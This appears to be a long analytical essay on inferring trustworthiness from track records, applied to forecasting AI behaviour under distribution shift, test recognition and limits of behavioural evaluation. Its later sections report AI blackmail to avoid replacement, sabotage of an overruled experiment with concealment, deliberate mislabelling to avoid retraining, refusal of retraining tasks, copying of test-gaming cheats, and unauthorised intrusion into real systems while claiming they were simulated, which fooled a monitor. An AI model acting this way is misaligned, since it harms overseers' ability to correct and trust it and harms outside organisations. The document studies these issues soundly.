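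How much candidates can gain by behaving well to win a role depends on what the people choosing them reward. Davidson, Lera and Mahari (2026), in *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion*, followed 2,588 judges of the lower district courts, 232 of whom rose to an appeals court. The strongest influence on promotion was political, and judges could not change it by ruling differently. The odds of promotion in a given year were about eight times higher when the sitting president belonged to the same party as the president who had first appointed the judge. Frequent reversals by higher courts lowered the chance of promotion, but the study measured reversals over a judge's whole time in the district court, so a few careful months would hardly change that figure.

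A record can still be useful even if the actor was auditioning for the role. Newspaper descriptions of Supreme Court nominees predicted their later votes very well, perhaps because the descriptions drew on careers that had lasted much longer than any vacancy on the Court.

### Reasons not to discount too much

If the board treated every honest act as a possible audition, no record could ever count in a candidate's favour. That would be an overreaction, partly because not all untrustworthy people calculate. Suppose half of them are patient opportunists who never breach at small stakes, and the other half are impulsive and breach 30 percent of the time. The chance that an untrustworthy actor gets through three small trials is then

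0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7³ = 0.67

and the likelihood ratio of three clean trials is about 1.5. More trials raise it, but never above 2, because the patient half always passes. A long record at small stakes is good at removing impulsive people. The untrustworthy people who remain are mostly patient ones.

Pretending can also lose an opportunist more than it is expected to gain. Suppose an opportunist gives up gains of 10 a year by behaving honestly, and the promotion is worth 200 but only 30 percent likely. The expected gain is 60, so giving up 80 over eight years of pretence would not be worthwhile. If strict auditors would have blocked most of the gains anyway, the opportunist might give up only 2 a year, or 16 over eight years, which is well below the expected gain.

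Many people also dislike lying for its own sake. Eilat and Neeman (2023) cite many experiments that document this dislike. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* assumes that each increase in the size of a lie adds more discomfort than the one before. If that holds for executives, some would resist a large, profitable fraud, provided that their discomfort grew as fast as the gain.

Habit might also help, since someone who files honest accounts for eight years to win promotion may come to do it without thinking. This is plausible but hard to test, because a person who became honest along the way has the same record as one who always was.

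An opportunist may also keep behaving well after the promotion. If being chief executive is worth 500 to her, she won't risk losing it for a gain of 200, though she would have risked a position worth 100. But the fear of losing the post no longer restrains her when she would lose it by being honest too. A chief executive who expects the board to dismiss her over a failed acquisition has little more to lose by hiding it.

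### Evidence that is hard to stage

The useful parts of a record are those that an opportunist would have found impossible or not worthwhile to produce. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists several reasons to believe someone who is trying to persuade, including two that also apply to conduct: people with favourable information can send the message more easily, or the message can be verified.

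The clearest case is conduct that the actor thought nobody would see. Suppose the payroll system paid the finance director's bonus twice in her second year, and she reported the error although nobody else had noticed. An opportunist who expected no one to find out would have kept the money. But the board needs some reason to think she believed nobody would find out. Someone who has been through several surprise audits may assume that any odd payment is another test, and a company that often plants temptations will teach its ambitious staff to expect them.

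The board can also consider when she learned the job would open. Suppose the chief executive announced his retirement plans two years ago, and 4 of the 11 tempting quarters came after that. Her conduct in the other 7 is less likely to have been part of an audition, but using only those quarters leaves less evidence and raises the 95 percent upper bound on her breach rate from 24 to 35 percent. The announcement date is also only a rough guide, since she may have wanted the top job from the day she arrived. The board could look for a time when she thought someone else would get it, or ask how she behaved at her previous employer after she had resigned and had little more to gain there from a good reputation.

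Honesty also counts if she gave up more by it than she could expect to gain by looking honest. A board could easily misjudge her prompt report of the late software project on this point. If the delay was bound to come out within a month, she gave up very little by announcing it first and earned a reputation for candour. If she could have kept it quiet until after the company set her bonus, the report may have cost her, say, $60,000. An opportunist would still have given that up if a reputation for candour improved her chance of a much larger salary. The report is stronger evidence if she made it when no promotion was in view, or to a superior likely to hold it against her.

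## Forecasting how an AI system will behave in new uses

An AI system can behave well in one job and badly in the next without any deception. A common reason is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested the system and those it later encounters. The system may have learned a rule that worked in all the old situations but fails in some of the new ones.

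### Two rules that fit the same record

The retailer's coding agent passed up 300 forbidden shortcuts while engineers reviewed its work. Its behaviour could be described as "never delete data without permission" or as "never propose a change that a reviewer would reject". Both descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as an engineer reads every change. On the live systems there would be no reviewer, so the second would no longer rule anything out.

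The record is equally probable under both rules, so it can't show which one the agent follows. Only a task on which the two rules lead to different actions can show that. If such tasks made up 1 percent of all tasks, a record of 300 tasks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But there may be no such tasks while engineers review every change, in which case a longer record wouldn't help.

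The best-known documented example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to get past enemies and obstacles, and rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had always earned the same reward as going for the coin.

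They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the program's abilities carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. A success rate can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained program got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, so the trained program probably got most of its coins because they happened to lie in its path.

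A little variety in training can correct the error, but it is hard to know in advance how much is enough. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the program's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which a program trained with coins throughout the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a large region before the program stopped using the corner as a guide.

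Current language models learn from far more varied material than the CoinRun program, which was trained for a single game, but they can still make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A and learned to choose answers by their position.

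A shift that looks trivial to a person can also matter. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) tested models on the same questions, each preceded by one of two strings of text. Training on questions with one string reduced performance on questions with the other to zero. The models were built to fail this way, so the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

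### When more training brings side effects

The retailer's supplier might also retrain the agent for its new job, which could change behaviour that the training did not target. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened each of 24 traits in three language models and measured the effect on the others. The typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended effect. Some side effects were unwelcome. For instance, models trained to be more cooperative also became more willing to comply with harmful requests.

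The best forecast of these side effects came from giving other models the same training, which correlated with the results at 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions from a description of the experiment correlated at about 0.35. So a supplier would learn more by measuring the retrained agent than by asking a human or AI expert to predict its behavior.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Developers can try to forecast an AI system's behaviour without knowing which rule it has learned, by running it on the situations it is likely to encounter. OpenAI tested this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used people's past conversations with one ChatGPT model to forecast how its successor would behave.

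The researchers removed identifying details from the conversations, chose user messages at random, and deleted everything after each one. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as the forecast. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations to check how accurate the forecast was.

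The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful or disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the others included inventing facts and misstating tool results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the other forecasts in retrospect.

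#### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

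Predicting which rates will rise or fall is a harder test. The researchers compared the simulation with a standard evaluation made of prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 percent) and the standard evaluation in 7 (54 percent). Three of the standard evaluation's six misses involved extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so it predicted no change.

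The table gives four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two forecasts were much better than assuming no change, and the last two were much worse. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, so it seems sensible to compare the simulation's forecast with the previous model's rate and investigate where they differ.

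In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation underestimated this behavior 21-fold. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and found that changes in what users asked contributed relatively little. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the service perfectly.

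Forecasts also become less accurate when the users change. When the researchers replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The forecasts were still accurate enough to be useful to outsiders who can't see a company's private data.

#### Recognising a test

A simulation made from real conversations also looks less like a test than a traditional evaluation does. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether each transcript came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain many of the judgements.

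These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They don't show that it behaves differently when it does.

#### What the simulation can't forecast

A simulation can only find failures that occur in the conversations it uses. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues do not claim to forecast such rare failures. They also warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, for example when it gets tools absent from the old conversations.

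The second limit matters more for the retailer because it wants to move an existing agent into a new job, whereas OpenAI was putting a new model into an existing one. The agent has no past conversations from operating live systems, but the engineers who do that job now have left logs. The retailer could take 400 past incidents, recreate each one on a copy of the systems as it stood just before an engineer acted, and let the agent decide what to do.

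To forecast how an AI will behave on live systems, a simulation has to respond to commands as those systems would. OpenAI's researchers simulated about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's own employees. They couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage they were trying to forecast, so they had another language model generate the tools' responses. That model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses, and read-only versions of online services. When a GPT-5.4 judge was asked to pick out the real session, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the model generating the responses lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6 percent.

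### When the agent joins a team

The retailer's agent has worked alone, so its record could be a poor guide if other agents already work on the live systems. In Vaid's experiments, each task was a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report such faults and not to write code just to pass the test. Working with other agents made little difference by itself. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, and 4 percent when they saw only honest work by teammates, but 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

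A low rate of cheating by single agents can therefore become a high rate in a team. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 1 percent chance of cheating on its own, and all of them can see work that an automated check has accepted. The chance that at least one cheats in the first round is

1 − 0.99^16 = 15%

If 94 percent of the others then copy it, the average rate in the second round is also about 15 percent, or 15 times the rate for an agent on its own.

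The effect varied widely between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for other tasks or for other models from the same developer. Vaid cites a different study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

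Agents may copy a cheat because they see it was accepted and take that as permission, or because it shows them a method that works. There is evidence for both. Changing only the label on a cheat from "rejected" to "accepted" made agents much more likely to copy it. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. A company that catches a cheat should probably also remove it from any log that other agents read, though Vaid did not test whether this works.

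The influence sometimes lasted beyond the first task. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent. But in the networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

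Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results therefore don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a real company.

### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has an unusually large record on public roads. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

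This has some outside support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes one exception, Austin, where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

A new city is also a distribution shift, but Waymo's safety record seems to carry over fairly well from one city to another. In the company's figures up to March 2026, its cars had between 0.57 and 0.93 injury crashes per million miles in each of five areas. The rates for human drivers ranged much more widely, from 2.0 to 7.3.

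Waymo's freeway rides turned out differently. In May 2026, a passenger in the San Francisco Bay Area posted that a Waymo had driven through cones and past construction trucks on a closed freeway while police chased it (SFist, 2026). Waymo halted freeway rides and took corrective steps. ABC7 News reports that it also recalled more than 3,800 vehicles after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times.

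The problem recurred when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In a separate incident, Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on ordinary streets.

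#### What 270 million miles could show

The total mileage was almost no help in predicting how the cars would handle construction closures on freeways. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers only on surface streets because, it says, its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison. It had allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

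The crash figures would also have missed much of the problem on any road. A car that drives into a closure and out again without hitting anything adds no crash to the record, even if workers had to jump out of its way. The chance d that a breach gets onto the record was therefore close to zero for this kind of failure.

The failure rate should also be measured per freeway closure rather than per mile. Thirteen entries in 270 million miles would be one every 21 million miles, which sounds negligible. If the cars had met 2,000 closures, however, they would have failed at one in every 154, and a human driver with that record would soon be fired. The 2,000 is hypothetical, and a regulator would need the real number to judge the risk.

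None of this counts against Waymo's record on city streets. A regulator could reasonably continue to allow the cars there but not on freeways, as California did.

### Checking a proposed new use

Before giving the coding agent access to the live systems, the retailer can list what would be new and compare each item with the logs. The table shows how such a list might begin.

| What could be new | On the live systems | What six months of coding covered |
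| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Alarms, outages and half-finished repairs | A few bug reports written during outages |
| Tools | Commands that delete data or change access rights | None, since an engineer applied every change |
| Users | Engineers in a hurry at three in the morning | Engineers planning work during office hours |
| Companions | Two other agents that write to a shared log | None, since it worked alone |

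The next step is to estimate how much of the new work each part of the record covers. Suppose 70 percent of the tempting tasks on the live systems would resemble a group of 250 clean occasions in the record, and 20 percent would resemble a group of 50. The remaining 10 percent would be unlike anything the agent has done. The rule of three gives upper bounds on the breach rate of 1.2 percent for the first group and 6 percent for the second. For the unfamiliar tasks the record sets no limit, so the bound is 100 percent. A rough upper limit for the whole job is therefore

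0.7 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 6% + 0.1 × 100% = 12%

Nearly all of this comes from the unfamiliar tenth. Another 250 clean occasions of the most familiar kind would lower the limit only to 11.6 percent, while a trial with 60 clean occasions of the unfamiliar kind would lower it to about 2.5 percent.

A trial adds most when it concentrates on situations missing from the record. Its total length can be misleading because a long trial may include few of them. Rules that California approved in April 2026 require makers of light driverless vehicles to complete 50,000 miles at each phase of testing (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car met one freeway closure every 5,000 miles, it would encounter ten in that distance. Handling all ten successfully would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent at closures.

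The retailer should also include cases in which plausible rules would lead to different actions. For the agent, these would be tasks where deleting data is the quickest repair and no engineer will read the command first. A wrong choice would do no harm on a copy of the systems. The trial should test new conditions together as well as separately, because a car that copes with roadworks in a city and with ordinary freeway traffic may still fail at roadworks on a freeway. At least some trials should combine an outage, a delete command and another agent's bad example in the shared log.

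## Judging an AI system before it holds real power

A trial on a copy of the live systems is safe, but its safety also makes it different from the job. An agent that could tell the copy from the original might behave well only on the copy.

The retailer can tolerate this problem because good backups make most mistakes on the live systems reversible too. The problem is much worse for an AI system powerful enough to do irreversible harm, for example by taking control away from the people who run it. Nobody can safely test such a system by giving it that power and watching what it does.

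### Why a safe test differs from real use

The argument that safe tests can't settle the matter has four premises:

1. A test of a system that nobody yet trusts has to limit the harm the system can do.
2. A useful deployment gives the system some real ability to do harm.
3. A capable enough system can use this difference to recognise at least some real situations.
4. A system with aims its developers would reject has reason to behave well until it recognises one.

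If all four are true, good conduct in tests is weak evidence that a system will behave well once it has real power. The reasoning resembles Sobel's model, in which an enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low.

An evaluator can collect evidence across most of the range between a harmless test and a dangerous deployment. A developer can let a model act on real systems where the worst outcome would do little harm, much as a bank gives a new trader a small limit. Deployments also vary in how much power they give a system, and the retailer's agent spent six months in one that gave it almost none. The exception is the dangerous end of the range, because nobody can safely test whether a system would cause a catastrophe by giving it a real chance to.

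Whether a system can recognise real situations depends on the system and the test. A copied database can return exactly the same responses as the original, and attempts to tell OpenAI's best simulated coding sessions from real ones succeeded only about half the time. But a system waiting for an opportunity needs to find only a few situations that couldn't be tests. A year of news or the replies of thousands of customers are much harder to fake than a database.

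The premise about unacceptable aims is the hardest to check. A system without such aims could recognise every test and still behave the same way in all of them. But an evaluator can't use good test results to show that a system has no such aims, because the argument is about whether those results are evidence of anything.

Measuring how well a model recognises tests runs into the same difficulty. A researcher could build a fake test and a fake deployment and see whether the model behaves differently in them. But both have to be safe, so a capable model could rightly treat both as tests. A model that can't distinguish the fake pair can be assumed unable to distinguish real tests from real use only if the fake pair is easier to tell apart. To show that it is, the researcher has to know which cues are present in real use, and one overlooked cue, such as a date later than any in the tests, could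 be enough for the model to recognise real use. Searching for such cues should help with models of roughly human ability, but less with more capable ones.

### Carlsmith's framework

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He separates safe inputs, on which developers can train and test an AI, from dangerous inputs, on which it would have a real chance of going rogue successfully. The AI has to behave well on the dangerous inputs even though its developers could study it only on the safe ones. If it takes control, the developers can't correct the mistake and try again.

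Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the moon without fully rehearsing the landing. And the AI only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will encounter, not on every one imaginable.

The problem is harder with AI than with Bob for several reasons. Even in a safe test, evaluators may be unable to tell whether an answer was honest, and training on their mistaken judgments can reward lying. Developers may also recognise bad behaviour without knowing how to train it away. Some situations can't be tested in advance, such as the AI becoming much more intelligent. The AI may be working against its testers, and nobody can yet read its internal processes well enough to rule that out. As AI becomes more capable, fewer inputs are safe to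 test, since a system that is extremely good at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

Carlsmith proposes that developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure it isn't faking. They then have to establish that this behaviour carries over to dangerous inputs, and write instructions that forbid going rogue. He expects writing the instructions to be the easiest part, because sabotage and attempts to take over plainly violate most reasonable instructions.

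If the retailer can rule out that the agent is faking good conduct, it can learn from smaller increases in the agent's power. For example, it could let the agent delete data that nobody needs and compare the agent's conduct before and after. Unchanged conduct would then be some evidence that more power wouldn't change it either. The retailer can't draw that conclusion without ruling out faking, because an agent waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would also show no change.

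### A theorem about behavioural tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the limit. An *alignment hypothesis* is a full account of how a system would behave in every possible interaction. The system may also receive a signal, z, which is any information correlated with being in a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe only a finite set of interactions.
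- A system's behaviour can depend on z.
- Two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the tested interactions and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test that looks only at behaviour in those interactions can tell the two hypotheses apart. The proof is short. For a given signal, the probability of any test transcript is the product, over all its steps, of

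P(input, given what came before) × P(action, given the input, what came before and z)

The first factor depends on the evaluator, so it is the same under both hypotheses. The second is also the same, because both hypotheses predict identical behaviour in the tests. Every transcript is therefore equally probable under both, even after averaging over the possible signals. The likelihood ratio is one, however many transcripts the evaluator collects from the same tests.

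The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such hypotheses exist. It doesn't require a system that notices tests, because two programs that agree on 10,000 test questions and disagree on the next one would also satisfy the assumption. Evaluation awareness makes the assumption more plausible, because a system that behaves well whenever a certain cue is present will match an aligned system (one that reliably pursues the intended goals) on every test that contains the cue.

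Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training methods to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when there were explicit signs of a test and behave differently without them. This shows that such systems can exist, but because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, it isn't evidence of how often normal training produces one. The theorem doesn't cover that question either.

How much a passed test should reassure an evaluator depends on the prior probability that the system misbehaves only outside tests. Suppose an evaluator gives an 80 percent chance that a system is aligned, 15 percent that it misbehaves openly and 5 percent that it misbehaves only outside tests. If thorough tests would expose all open misbehaviour, a pass raises the chance that the system is aligned to 80/85, or 94 percent. The other 6 percent is the chance that it misbehaves only outside tests, and further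 tests of the same kind can't reduce it. An evaluator who had put that chance at 0.1 percent to begin with would find the same pass very reassuring. Santos-Grueiro also rejects the conclusion that behavioural tests are uninformative.

A second result limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

Here V is the largest difference between tests and deployment in the probability of any set of actions, and I measures how much the system's observations reveal about which of the two it is in. If the only cue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55 percent of the time, I is about 0.005 nats, and the system's breach rate in deployment could be at most 10 percentage points above its rate in tests. Ten independent cues of the same quality would raise the limit to about 32 points.

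A small average difference between a system's conduct in tests and in real use can still hide rare opportunities to misbehave. If one real decision in 1,000 could not be part of a test, and the system misbehaves only in those cases, its overall rate of misbehavior is 0.1 percentage points higher in real use than in tests. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would then commit 100 breaches a day.

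### Models that behave worse when a situation seems real

The easiest tests to run describe a situation and ask a language model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers probably don't represent how an agent built on the same model would act. A questionnaire states the relevant facts in a few lines and offers two or three options. An agent has to find those facts in messages and files, can take many different actions, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. They concede that their evidence is preliminary, but a board would have similar doubts about a candidate's assurance that she would never falsify the accounts.

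Other tests place an agent in a simulated workplace. In Anthropic's best-known scenario from 2025, a model had access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of tested scenarios.

In one variant, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to first consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This pattern is dangerous because tests would make the model look safer than it is. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and more careful reasoning in some runs might have led to both more suspicion and less blackmail.

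Gulf News reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic later attributed the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and said its newer models no longer behave this way. Good results in such scenarios may not mean much. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out the full results of a set of extreme scenarios. The model had often mentioned that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency.

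Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up with new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, managers had overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment on another model. As the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In 12 runs, it mentioned that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicions made no clear difference.

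The other 11 models concealed an intervention in only one of 220 runs. But the researchers were looking for failures and had refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with no concealed sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 14 percent.

A more controlled experiment by Lynch and colleagues varied the stated consequences of the models' answers. Each model read transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction. The right answer was always no. When the prompt included a warning that this answer would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When the stated consequence was reversed, it was wrong 17 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74 and 3 percent.

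Only the stated consequence changed, which is strong evidence that it influenced the answers. Models from other developers made far fewer such errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. The result also matters when one AI model is used to grade another, since the grader may misreport what it sees. A stricter definition of the labels reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 7 percent, but the model then usually declined to give a usable label.

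The UK AI Security Institute's tests in simulated AI research had more reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 opportunities to sabotage safety research and found no confirmed sabotage. Two Claude models often refused tasks openly, including some that would have contributed to their own retraining.

The researchers also measured how often the models recognised the tests. When it could reason first, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36 percent. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell a simulated session from a real one only 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise.

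Part of that suspicion may be harmless. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic simulation from suspicion caused by the task. An agent that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to retrain its successor will also suspect one when a real company asks, so the test could still predict its real conduct fairly well. But the researchers acknowledge that a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught could have passed every one of these tests.

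### Models that behave worse when nothing seems real

A model can also do harm because it treats a real situation as a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents occurred during cybersecurity exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

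Claude Mythos 5 did the most worrying things. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't. Anthropic at first treated this as an honest mistake, but later decided it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic reached that view partly by editing the evidence at points in the original record and rerunning the model from there. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. The company calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

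The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In the original run, an unreleased research model stopped once it realised the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns. The original record alone would have made it look more cautious than it was.

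Anthropic suspects that training may contribute to the problem. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure whether it is in one may tend to assume that it is. It may also have learned that careless actions in simulations have no consequences.

Tests can overstate or understate the danger, depending on what triggers the bad conduct. Suppose a model classifies 80 percent of test situations and 5 percent of real ones as tests. It commits a breach in 30 percent of the situations that trigger its worse behaviour and in 1 percent of the others.

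| When the model behaves worse | Breach rate in tests | Breach rate in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it takes a situation to be real | 6.8% | 28.6% |
| When it takes a situation to be a test | 24.2% | 2.5% |

The model in the second row looks about ten times worse in tests than it is. But about 60 percent of its breaches in deployment come from the few real situations it mistakes for tests. A developer could reduce these breaches by giving the model clearer evidence of whether it is being tested, but this wouldn't help with a model that explains such evidence away.

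Anthropic tried to measure the problem with a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what these models would do to real systems, particularly because the simulation was designed to provoke misconduct.

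The written reasoning also misled software meant to detect such behaviour. One monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers gave it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. For this kind of breach, the chance of detection d was higher when the monitor worked without the model's explanation.

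### Misconduct outside planned tests

Conduct that nobody planned to measure avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, sometimes by working around a restriction. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

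The cases are good evidence that such conduct occurs on real sites, including when the model does internal work for its developer. A breach rate can't be calculated from them without knowing how many times Claude met a similar restriction and respected it.

Even a very large search does not provide that number. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Most of those transcripts probably offered no comparable opportunity, so their total is a poor denominator, like Waymo's total mileage. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had also missed a set in which Claude had internet access, including the transcript that contained the fourth incident.

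In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the number of runs is known, so a rate can be calculated. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, with its usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 percent, with a plausible range of about 11 to 35 percent. This rate applies to a model attempting a hacking exercise without those safeguards and would be a bad estimate for ordinary office work.

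The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic has also cut web access in all its internal tests. Both decisions protect outsiders but make the tests less like the deployments they are supposed to predict, and the institute's test produced unusually direct evidence partly because it wasn't fully safe.

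### Does evidence from before an AI gains power carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI's track record before it holds real power mostly doesn't show how it will behave afterward. They say researchers can test their methods only before an AI is able to overpower humanity, but the methods have to work on the first attempt once it is. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve to repair a design fault.

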